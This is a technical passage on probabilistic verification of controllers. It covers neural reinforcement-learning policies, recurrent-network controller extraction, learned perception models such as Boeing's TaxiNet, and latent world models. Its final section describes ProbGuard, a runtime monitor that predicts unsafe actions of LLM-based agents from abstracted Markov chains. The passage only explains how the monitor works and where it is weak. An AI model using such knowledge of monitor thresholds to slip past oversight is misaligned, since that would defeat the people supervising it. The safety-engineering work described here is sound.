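| Drone, sees 1 cell | 1,226 | 0.884 to 0.957 | 7,200 s | 0.890 | 427 s | 0.942 |
| Drone, sees 2 cells | 1,226 | 0.964 to 0.976 | 7,200 s | 0.971 | 733 s | 0.974 |

For the 20×20 grid world, HSVI-RP explored about 12,000 beliefs and nearly closed the gap between its lower and upper bounds, while the grid method's upper bound stayed at 1. Having both bounds also lets a program detect when it can stop. On four of the models, SAYNT found a nearly optimal controller within 377 seconds but kept running until the time limit because it had no way to detect this.

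On the drone models, SAYNT found better policies and the grid method gave better upper bounds. For each model, all the methods bound the same Pmax, so a user can combine the highest lower bound with the lowest upper bound. This puts Pmax between 0.890 and 0.942 for the drone that sees one cell, and between 0.971 and 0.974 for the drone that sees two. Ho and colleagues suspect that large end components make the upper bounds uninformative on these models, and suggest detecting such components during the search. They also expect HSVI-RP to benefit from starting with a controller from PAYNT, since HSVI-RP's own initial policy has a lower bound of 0 on most models.

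## Verifying a learned policy against a known model

The methods so far search for a good policy or bound what any policy can achieve. Often someone has already trained a neural network to control the system, and the question is how likely the system is to fail under that network. A neural policy takes the state as a list of numbers and returns a score for each action. It either takes the action with the highest score or converts the scores into probabilities and samples an action from them. Reinforcement learning trains the network by running the policy many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusting the weights to raise the average reward. A policy with a high average reward can still have rare, dangerous failures. Given a model of the environment, a model checker can compute the probability of such a failure, though errors in the model are a separate problem.

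Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than computing Pmax. The harder part is finding out what the network does in every state that matters.

### Querying the network in every reachable state

COOL-MC is a tool that connects neural policies to Storm. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe how it builds the induced Markov chain:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state to the network and record the action it picks.
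3. Look up this action in the model and add its possible next states with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state, but stop at states where the property is already decided.
5. Let Storm compute the probability in the finished chain.

In the crossing example, suppose the network scouts in A and crosses in B. The program needs only two queries to build the chain, and Storm computes a probability of 5/7 of reaching G. If the network dashed in A, the program would not need to query it about B.

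COOL-MC only needs the network to return an action, so it works with any architecture. The result applies to the exact weights tested, so further training requires a new check.

The chain can be much smaller than the MDP. In a taxi model with 8,576 states, one trained policy reaches only 252. A policy that avoids two obstacles on a 10×10 grid reaches 1,000,000 of 1,077,628 states, but keeping only one action per state cuts the number of transitions from about 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but solved the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of RAM. Building the chain took 52 minutes and solving it took four. On a 12×12 grid, solving the chain also failed.

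A network that draws its actions at random also induces a Markov chain. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′). *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) verifies such policies. Fixing the policy may no longer reduce the number of states, because softmax, the usual formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities, gives every action a positive probability. The chain then contains every state that any policy can reach.

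Gross and colleagues also analyse what happens when a sensor is less precise than the one used in training. Suppose the taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, COOL-MC allows every action the network would take at any of the three. This leaves some choices open, so the result is an MDP, and its Pmin and Pmax give the best and worst cases.

### A blood bank's orders

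Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, a later paper on the same tool, studies a blood bank that orders platelets, which expire within about five days. The state records the weekday, the stock at each remaining shelf life, the pending order and the phase of the day. Demand is random. In training, each unit of unmet demand cost five times as much as an expired unit. The table compares the trained network with the policy that minimises the probability of running out:

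| | States | Transitions | Probability of running out within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, from the full MDP | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Trained network, from its induced chain | 5,209 | 41,987 | 0.029 |

Each day takes two steps, so the 200-step limit covers 100 days. The query needs a limit because the blood bank never closes, and if running out remains possible from every state, it eventually happens with probability 1.

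The network's risk is almost 100 million times the minimum, partly because the network also had to limit waste. The comparison was possible only because the full MDP still fitted in memory. With a finer model, COOL-MC might still be able to compute the network's risk, but not the minimum.

Once the chain exists, further queries take little work. Gross found a probability of 0.015 that the stock stays at five units or more until it suddenly drops to zero, so about half of all shortages come without a period of low stock that could warn the staff. Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with one of 6 and rebuilt the chain, and the risk of a shortage was nearly unchanged.

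*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to intensive care. The states in its model are plain numbers, so COOL-MC first translates them into clinical observations and adds labels that doctors can use in their queries.

### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

Counting how often a policy picks an optimal action is simpler than model checking but can be misleading, as Gross (2026) shows in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. In these experiments, large language models wrote the weights of policy networks directly, without training them. The language models received the environment's PRISM code, the requirement and the shape of the network, and Storm then checked the resulting policies.

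Writing weights by hand is possible because simple neurons can encode rules. Let relu(z) be the larger of z and 0. For a whole number f, such as a fuel level, the difference

relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. Further neurons can combine such tests into rules like "if the fuel is low, drive to the petrol station".

Two language models each wrote three networks for each of three environments, which had between 17 and 14,551 states. All 18 networks came within 10⁻⁴ of the optimal probability on the first attempt. Each network had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

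Gross measured each network's accuracy as the share of states in which its highest-scoring action is optimal. Two of the 18 networks had an accuracy of only 39%, but still completed two taxi jobs with probability 1. Their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

In a second test, the taxi also had to have at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger, until it had finished both jobs. In one of the six runs, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, at an accuracy of 37.9%. The language model then received a list of states with wrong actions and edited the weights. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability fell to 0. The language model received Storm's result as feedback, and its next edit restored the probability to 1.

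Accuracy weights every state equally, while the probability of reaching the goal depends on the states that the policy visits. The model has up to 6,880 relevant states, so an accuracy of 98.4% can leave about 110 mistakes. A single mistake is enough to reduce the probability to 0 if the taxi always passes through the state where it occurs.

Even 100% accuracy would not be enough. In the crossing example, "back" ties with "cross" in B, so a network that scouts in A and goes back in B has perfect accuracy but never reaches the goal.

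A verified probability also doesn't cover events after the property has been decided. Gross tested the six networks written for two taxi jobs on a model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and two with probability 0. The original check could not reveal this difference because it had stopped at the second job.

### Dividing continuous states into boxes

COOL-MC works only when the number of reachable states is finite, but a pendulum's angle and speed can take any value in a range. If each step has finitely many possible outcomes, a policy still reaches finitely many states in k steps from a single starting point. However, a useful guarantee has to cover a whole region of starting points, which contains infinitely many.

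Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by grouping states into boxes, each given by a range for every variable. Their networks always take the highest-scoring action, but the equipment sometimes carries it out incorrectly. In the experiments, each action happened twice with probability 0.2. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a box of possible starting points.
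2. Split it until the network picks the same action everywhere in each part.
3. For each part and each possible fault, compute a box that contains all the resulting next states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new boxes until the time limit k. Treat every box that contains a failure state as a failure.
5. Compute the maximum probability of failure within k steps in the resulting MDP.

The network has already fixed all the actions, so the choice in this MDP is between the parts of a box. This choice represents missing information about where in the box the system is. The maximum over these choices is therefore an upper bound on the risk from every point in the starting box.

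For step 2, the program adds an output to the network that is negative exactly where the network picks a given action. It then bounds this output over the box by passing the input ranges through the network layer by layer. If the upper bound is negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is positive, it picks the action nowhere in the box. Otherwise, the program halves the box along its longest side and tries again on each half.

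For a pendulum and a limit of seven steps, this produced about 160,000 abstract states. The program then split the high-risk starting boxes. After 50 such refinements, the model had about 225,000 states, and more of the starting region was provably safe.

### Networks that choose at random

If the network draws its actions at random, the probabilities usually change from point to point, so splitting cannot make them constant within a box. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound them instead. The network turns its scores z into probabilities by the softmax formula

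π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. An optimisation program finds the lowest and highest score of each action in the box. An action's probability is at most the value obtained from its own highest score and the lowest scores of the others, and the lower bound uses the opposite extremes.

Suppose the crossing example's state A stands for a small box of positions. The score of "dash" is 0 throughout the box, while that of "scout" varies from 1.386 to 2.197. The probability of scouting then lies between 0.8 and 0.9. In B, the network always crosses. If q is the probability of scouting, the values are

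- x(A) = (1 − q) · 0.7 + q · x(B);
- x(B) = 0.5 + 0.3 · x(A).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(A) = (0.7 − 0.2q) / (1 − 0.3q). This is about 0.7105 for q = 0.8 and 0.7123 for q = 0.9. Scouting is always better than dashing here, so these are the lowest and highest possible values of x(A), even if q changes between visits. The risk of an accident is therefore at most about 0.29, which proves that the network satisfies P≤0.3 [F failure].

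The result is far more precise than the interval for q because scouting and dashing have almost the same value. If one of the two actions led directly to an accident, the uncertainty about q would affect the result much more.

In larger models, robust value iteration solves the resulting interval MDP. The program maximises the risk over both the parts of each box and the probabilities within the intervals, so the result is again an upper bound. Minimising over the intervals alone would not give a lower bound, because the program would still pick the most dangerous part of each box.

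### Where to split, and what it costs

The spread of a box is the largest difference between the upper and lower probability of any action. The 2022 method splits a box until its spread is below a chosen limit. Computing the exact spread is slow, so the program first evaluates the network at 1,000 random points in the box. If the action probabilities at these points already differ too much, the program splits the box without computing the exact spread. It chooses the cut that best separates points where some action has a high probability from points where that action has a low probability.

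The method also works with octagons and other shapes with flat sides. These are results for a ball that a paddle must keep bouncing, a car that must not hit the one ahead, and a pendulum:

| System | Steps | Shape | Limit on the spread | Abstract states | Upper bound on the risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | boxes | 0.1 | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |
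| Car | 7 | boxes | 0.5 | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Car | 7 | boxes | 0.33 | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes | 0.5 | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 |

For the car, the smaller spread reduced the bound to about a quarter but took almost three times as long. The true risk was the same in all four runs, so the differences come entirely from the abstraction.

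To save time, the program can merge a new box into an older one that contains it. For the ball, this cut the running time with boxes from 91 to 30 minutes but raised the bound on the risk from 0.006 to 0.63. The analysis with octagons proves that the risk is 0, so a high bound from this method does not show that a policy is dangerous.

### Why the bounds widen with time

Each step replaces the true set of next states with a simpler shape that contains it, and the next step starts from that larger shape. Suppose a system rotates every state by 45 degrees around a fixed point. A square of side 1 becomes tilted, and the smallest upright box around it has side √2. After seven steps, the box has a side of about 11.3, although the true set is still a square of side 1. An octagon can represent the tilted square exactly, which helps explain why octagons often give better bounds.

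A larger box is more likely to overlap with a failure state, and the network's actions vary more within it. The program can split the box again, but each part can lead to several new boxes, so the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The limits of 6, 7 and 20 steps in the table are typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. For comparison, the pendulum policy in their 2020 paper trained on runs of up to 1,000 steps.

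For systems without randomness, a 2021 method by Bacci and colleagues can prove that a neural policy keeps the system safe forever. It looks for a safe region that the system never leaves, so it does not have to follow the system step by step.

### Extracting a controller from a recurrent network

When the state is hidden, a policy needs memory. A recurrent neural network stores this memory in a hidden vector, a list of real numbers that the network updates after each observation. Each state of the induced chain then consists of an environment state and a hidden vector. The vector can take a new value at every step, so the chain can have infinitely many states, like the belief MDP.

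Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, avoid this problem by extracting a finite-state controller:

1. Insert a small layer of B neurons that rounds the hidden vector to a code, in which each entry is −1, 0 or 1.
2. Simulate the modified network in the POMDP and record which codes occur and how they change.
3. Use these codes as the memory states of a controller, and query the network for its action probabilities in each one.
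4. Build the Markov chain of the POMDP under this controller and check it with PRISM.

If the controller violates the requirement, the program checks the controller's decisions in the critical states. If these are close to random, the network probably had too little training data from those states, so it gets more. If they are clear but wrong, the program increases B to give the controller more memory.

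In a navigation task with 160,000 states, a controller with nine memory states had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle. The whole process took just over two hours. PRISM's method for POMDPs ran out of memory on a version with 625 states.

The number of possible codes is 3ᴮ, which is 27 for B = 3, 59,049 for B = 10 and about 3.5 billion for B = 20. Only codes that occur in the simulations become memory states, and the largest controller in these experiments had 16 states. But a network with a complicated memory may need many more, which would make the chain larger.

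Hudák and colleagues avoid the exponential number of codes by choosing the number of memory states directly. They train a second network, whose memory can be in only one of these states at a time, to imitate the first. The table shows success probabilities for controllers with three memory states. SAYNT had 30 minutes per model, about as long as training and extraction took together.

| Model | States | Original network, simulated | Extracted controller, verified | SAYNT |
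|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The guarantee covers only the extracted controller, so the real system should run that controller. The figures for the original network come from 512 simulated runs of each trained network. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for a single network at about 0.06 with 95% confidence.

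Extraction loses more performance when one controller must work in many different POMDPs. On one such task, the performance gap between the network and the extracted controller grew as the network improved. An imitation with continuous memory performed as well as the original network, which shows that the controller's limited memory caused the loss.

### Sampling the hidden states instead

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the original network and ask a narrower question. Suppose a robot is next to an obstacle. Its hidden vector depends on how it got there, and some vectors may make it drive into the obstacle. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share of possible hidden vectors that lead to such a bad action:

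1. During training, record the environment states together with the network's hidden vectors.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether a given hidden vector can occur in a given state.
3. For the state in question, generate random vectors and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of these vectors and count the bad actions.

The error has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty of that measurement, and the sampling error in step 4. For a total error of 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, these can be 1, 2 and 2 points, respectively. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 10,400 samples to test the classifier and the same number of accepted vectors for step 4.

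The method needs only a fraction of a second for the sampling, while a baseline that covers the hidden vectors exhaustively soon becomes too slow. These are averages for robots that must avoid obstacles on a grid:

| Grid | Share of vectors with a bad action | Error at 99% confidence | Sampling time | Baseline time | Share without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.42% | 1.00 points | 0.03 s | 216 s | 23.87% |
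| 8×8 | 13.37% | 1.05 points | 0.02 s | 1,051 s | 21.24% |
| 16×16 | 0.79% | 2.61 points | 0.02 s | over 45 min | 4.94% |

The classifier is necessary because most random vectors never occur in practice, and including them exaggerates the problem, as the last column shows. On the largest grid, the error is more than three times the estimate, so the true share could be 0 or above 3%, and estimating such rare mistakes accurately requires many more samples.

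The guarantee also depends on the training data. If training never produced certain hidden vectors, the classifier may reject them, and a test on similar data would not reveal this. The error bound assumes that the classifier is as reliable on random vectors as on the test data.

Most importantly, 13.37% is not the probability of a collision, because it weights every possible vector equally, however rarely it occurs, and leaves out how likely the robot is to reach the state. Model checking an extracted controller accounts for both.

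### Single steps and whole runs

Much of the research on verifying neural policies checks a single decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and a program checks whether any of the inputs leads to an unsafe output. For example, the inputs could be all sensor readings close to "obstacle straight ahead", and the unsafe output could be "drive forward". The check needs no model of the environment. The problem is NP-hard for common networks, but mature tools exist, and many can prove that small changes to the input never change the decision.

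Such a proof does not bound the probability of failure over a whole run. Suppose a network chooses "dash" for every possible sensor reading in A. Its decision is robust, but the traveller still has an accident with probability 0.3. Conversely, a network can fail a step-wise check in a state that it never reaches.

Multi-step verification includes the environment's response to each action. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. Their overview lists only three multi-step tools, and they found no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods. They classify the controller extraction of Carr and colleagues as step-wise, but this label does not fit the final result, because PRISM computes a probability over whole runs.

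Proofs about single steps can guarantee safety for a whole run. If the network's action from every state in a safe region leads only to states in that region, a system that starts there stays safe forever. Control engineers prove this with functions called barrier certificates, but checking them requires knowing how the environment responds.

If each step from the region can instead lead to failure with probability at most p, and otherwise stays in the region, the risk over k steps is at most k · p. For p = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 over 200 steps, but it reaches 1 at 1,000 steps and is uninformative from there on. Without a time limit, the bound is useful only if p is 0.

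## Learned perception and learned models of the environment

Checking a policy over a whole run requires a model of how the environment responds, and often nobody can write one by hand. For example, there is no formula for the images a camera will produce on a wet taxiway at dusk. In such cases, part or all of the model has to be learned from data. A model checker still computes correct probabilities for such a model, but they apply to the real system only if the learned part is accurate enough.

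### Replacing a vision network by a table

Boeing is developing an experimental system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its vision network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. A controller then decides whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, verified a simplified version as follows:

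1. Divide the distance into five ranges and the heading into three.
2. Run the network on 11,108 labelled images, and count how often it outputs each range when another is the true one.
3. Turn these counts into probabilities.
4. Put the probabilities in place of the camera and the network, add the controller and the aircraft's movement, and model check the resulting Markov chain.

The table for the heading is:

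| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 | 7,035 |
| left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 | 2,101 |
| right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 | 1,972 |

The size of the table depends only on the number of ranges, so the method works for networks of any size. PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps.

The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. If the aircraft starts on the line and heads straight, the published tables give a probability of 0.614 that it continues straight in the first step, 0.266 that it turns right and 0.121 that it turns left. A single wrong turn is harmless, but a second one in the same direction exceeds the permitted angle. The probability of failure is about 0.010 after two steps and 0.026 after three. Nearly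 all of this risk comes from right turns, because the network recognises a heading to the right only about half the time.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check that looks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. About 82% of images pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. On the images that pass, heading accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, and the probability of failure within two steps falls from 0.010 to 0.004. The model treats the ten images as independent, which is optimistic because if a low sun spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next nine too.

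### Errors that depend on more than the state

The whole table rests on a similar assumption, namely that the probability of each error depends only on the current range, whatever happened before. Real errors tend to persist because their causes do. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this matters. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimates the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then built a separate table for each condition and computed the worst-case probability of failure within 40 steps for an aircraft that very probably starts on the line and heads straight:

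| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 0.030 |
| bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark throughout | 0.551 |
| one table for all images | 0.307 |

Using the single table amounts to sampling the lighting again at every step. The result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

Separate tables solve this problem only for conditions that someone has anticipated and collected images for. Within each condition, the errors must still depend on the abstract state alone. Watson and colleagues can combine the conditions in any order, because they compute a summary of each 20-step stretch once and multiply the summaries. This took about 80 seconds in total, while PRISM needed 482 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright stretches.

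Detection also depends on the position within a range. An automatic brake may detect an obstacle more reliably at 20 metres than at 25, although both distances belong to the same abstract state. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, therefore replace each probability with an interval, which produces an interval MDP. They first compute a confidence interval for the average detection rate in each range. They then fit a smooth curve to all the data and extend the interval by the amount the curve changes within that range.

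They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. The car started 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and it crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The intervals from the full method contained the true risk for every range width they tried. Without the second step, the intervals contained it only for narrow ranges. An older method without confidence intervals missed the true risk every time.

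The proof that the full method is correct assumes that the fitted curve never underestimates the variation within a range. The experiment also assumes that detection depends only on distance, since the 181,000 training images came from cars driving at a constant 6 metres per second.

Geng, Waite and Turnquist (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid the table. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to find an error margin that will hold for new data from the same source with a chosen probability. Geng and colleagues let this margin vary with the system's state, so a few difficult states don't widen it everywhere. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead replaces perception with a learned network that takes the state and some random inputs. The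 verifier bounds the network's output over ranges of states and random inputs. These bounds cover every output the substitute network can produce, but they don't cover a real image that leads to an observation outside the network's range.

### Small samples and new environments

Confidence intervals also matter for errors that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 headings to the left as headings to the right, so the table lists 0 for this error, but the true rate could be as high as 0.0018 at 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final result, but within their two-hour limit they could do so only for horizons of up to four steps, and they left out the transitions they had never observed.

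Interval MDPs handle longer runs. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use them and also test whether the intervals still hold in a new environment. They collect new data there, compute a distribution over the possible error rates in each abstract state, and measure how much of that distribution lies inside the old intervals. In a simulated task where an agent must reach a waypoint, four test sets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten environments with a large shift in the sensor's error all scored 0, and the agent succeeded in at most 50.5% of the runs there. They left smaller shifts out of the comparison because the correct label for them was unclear.

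The reported score is the median over all abstract states, so it describes a typical state, whereas a guarantee would need the intervals to hold in every state that matters. The bounds can also be loose. In the original environment, the agent succeeded in every test run, but the verified lower bound was 0.58. Peper and colleagues report a bound of 0.9991 for a vision-based car that must climb out of a valley, but the starting points they name are already close to the goal and near top speed.

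In these models the controller reacts to the latest estimate. A controller that remembers earlier estimates can do better, and the problem then becomes a POMDP whose observation probabilities are known only as intervals. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses such a model to build a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. The paper starts from a shield for a system that knows its true state, which allows an action only if the system then stays in a safe region with probability at least γ (not a discount factor here). The paper's shield tracks every belief that is consistent with the intervals and the observations so far. It allows an action only if, under each of these beliefs, the first shield would allow it with probability at least β.

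Each step is then safe with probability at least βγ, and H steps are all safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. If β and γ are both 0.99, the guaranteed probability for 100 steps is only 0.13. Scarbro and Mangal let the error rates change from step to step within their intervals, which covers some persistent errors. It would not cover a change from bright to dark if the intervals came from the pooled TaxiNet images. The pooled accuracy for the heading is 70%, with a margin of about one percentage point, so 91% and 54% are both far outside the interval.

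Tracking all these beliefs takes a lot of computation. The version with a guarantee works on the smaller of the four benchmarks but not on the largest models. A version that samples beliefs needs less computation and handles larger models, but it has no guarantee.

### Latent models

So far, only perception was learned from data, and the movement of the aircraft or car was known. With a latent model, the movement is learned too. A latent model is a small model over learned latent states, with its own rewards and transition probabilities, trained to imitate a larger environment. An encoder φ maps each environment state s to a latent state φ(s).

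Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepMDP, which trains the encoder and the latent model with two losses:

- The reward loss L_R is the difference between the real reward and the latent model's reward.
- The transition loss L_P is the distance between two distributions over the next latent state. One comes from taking a real step and encoding the result, and the other from the latent model.

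The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If L_R and L_P are the largest losses over all states and actions, then for a policy that acts on latent states, the real value V and the latent value V̄ satisfy

|V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ (L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and K limits how quickly the latent value changes between nearby latent states. DeepMDP was mainly a way to learn better representations, and adding its losses improved the scores of a reinforcement learning agent on Atari games. Its latent states are continuous, so a standard model checker cannot process them.

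Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) made the latent states discrete in their variational auto-encoded MDP (VAE-MDP). A variational auto-encoder compresses data into a short code from which a second network can reconstruct it. In a VAE-MDP the code is a string of bits, so ten bits give 1,024 latent states. The method starts from a trained neural policy and learns a simpler policy that imitates it on the latent states. The result is a finite MDP with a known policy, which a model checker can analyse.

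### What the guarantee covers

For reachability, the bound becomes simpler. Suppose the encoder never merges a target state with another state, and any two different latent states count as distance 1. Then K is at most 1 and the reward loss disappears. Let D be the largest difference between the real and the latent value. One step adds at most L_P to the difference and the discount shrinks the total, so D ≤ γ · (L_P + D). Solving for D gives

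D ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

This guarantee covers only discounted reachability. With γ = 1, the inequality becomes D ≤ L_P + D, which holds for any D and so gives no bound. Discounting by γ has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − γ after every step. A guarantee with γ = 0.95 therefore concerns the chance of reaching the target before a random stop that comes after 20 steps on average, and it gives little information about an accident in step 1,000.

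The choice of a discounted logic is partly deliberate. Delgrange (2026) points out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that learning to satisfy general LTL requirements is intractable, while a discounted logic allows PAC guarantees from samples.

Nobody can measure the largest loss over all states of a big environment, so Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez use the average loss over the states that the latent policy visits in the long run. The same argument bounds the average difference in values. The bound for a single state is this average bound divided by the share of time the system spends in that state. If a dangerous state makes up 0.1% of visits, its bound is 1,000 times weaker than the average bound.

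To estimate the transition loss, the program runs the policy in the environment. At each step, it records the probability p that the latent model assigned to the latent state that came next. The average of 1 − p is an upper bound on the loss. With about 15,000 independent samples, the average is accurate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

This estimate can be very pessimistic when the environment is random. A perfect model of "cross" in the crossing example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has a true loss of 0, but the average of 1 − p is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. With γ = 0.95, the bound on the difference in values would be almost 12, although values never exceed 1. The estimate is useful only when the next latent state is nearly certain. Delgrange also calls current estimates of this kind conservative and says they often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment.

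### Later latent models and hidden states

The VAE-MDP trained slowly and sometimes learned poor transition probabilities. In 2023 the same three researchers published its successor, the Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP (WAE-MDP). It reduces the Wasserstein distance between the original policy's whole behaviour in the environment and the simpler policy's whole behaviour in the latent model, and the transition loss is one of the terms it minimises. It trained up to ten times as fast as the VAE-MDP, and its latent models were generally more accurate. The experiments used small, standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and included a simple check of how soon the system would fail. The guarantees are again for discounted values.

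Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to partial observation in *The Wasserstein Believer*. Their program learns a latent POMDP and a network that updates a belief over latent states. An extra loss measures how far this belief is from the one Bayes' rule gives in the latent model. If all the losses are small, the latent belief is enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. The trained policy uses only observations, but training also requires the true state, which a simulator can provide and a robot in the field usually can't.

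### Why small errors grow

Without discounting, the error of a learned model can grow with every step. Suppose that in each step the model and the real system agree except with probability ε. The probability that they have parted ways at some point in k steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is at most k · ε. For ε = 0.01, the two bounds are:

| Steps | k · ε | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
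| 50 | 0.5 | 0.395 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.993 |

After 100 steps the simple bound is uninformative, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The second bound remains informative for longer, but it is also of little use after 100 steps.

A better proof would not help in general. Suppose a robot patrols a building and falls down the stairs with probability 0.01 at each time step, but the learned model has no such transition because the training data contained no falls. The risk in the model is 0 for any number of time steps. The real risk is 0.634 after 100 time steps and tends to 1, exactly as in the last column. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the discounted risk is 0.16, within the bound of 0.19. At γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 0.99.

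The error is much smaller for short tasks. For a fixed policy, the error in a reachability probability is at most ε times the expected number of steps until the model reaches a final state. "Scout, then cross" takes an average of 20/7 (about 2.9) steps, so an error of 0.01 per step changes the result by less than 0.03.

A system can also recover from its errors. Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's position that holds at the start and end of each stretch, provided no failure has occurred. If each stretch fails with probability at most ε, the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. With bright light throughout, they proved this for ε = 0.01 per stretch of 20 steps. If the lighting can change in any order between stretches, ε rises to 0.306, and the bound exceeds 0.8 after five stretches. For a simulated racing car on straight track, they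 proved a risk of 0 for any number of stretches. These proofs assume that the probabilities in the tables are exact, so the bounds cover how failures accumulate in the model but not the added effect of errors in the tables.

A latent model's average loss may also not reflect its error under a new policy because, as Marzari and colleagues note, a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. A better policy may visit states that were rare in the training data, where nobody has measured the model's error. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the forklifts that use it are missing from the training data.

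### Markov chains from the traces of agents

The same approach can describe agents based on large language models, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as opening a file or switching on a stove. The full state of such an agent includes its entire conversation, so the abstraction has to be drastic. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that tries to predict unsafe behaviour before it occurs:

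1. An expert picks a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is an abstract state.
2. The program records many runs of the agent and counts the transitions between abstract states.
3. It turns the counts into the probabilities of a Markov chain.
4. While the agent works, a model checker computes the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from the current one. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

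In one household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times. The chain gives this transition a probability of 0.168. To avoid treating unseen transitions as impossible, the program adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible. If the constant is 1 and four transitions are possible, one that never occurred in 184 visits gets a probability of 1/188, about 0.005. The choice of constant can therefore affect the estimated probability of a rare failure more than the data do.

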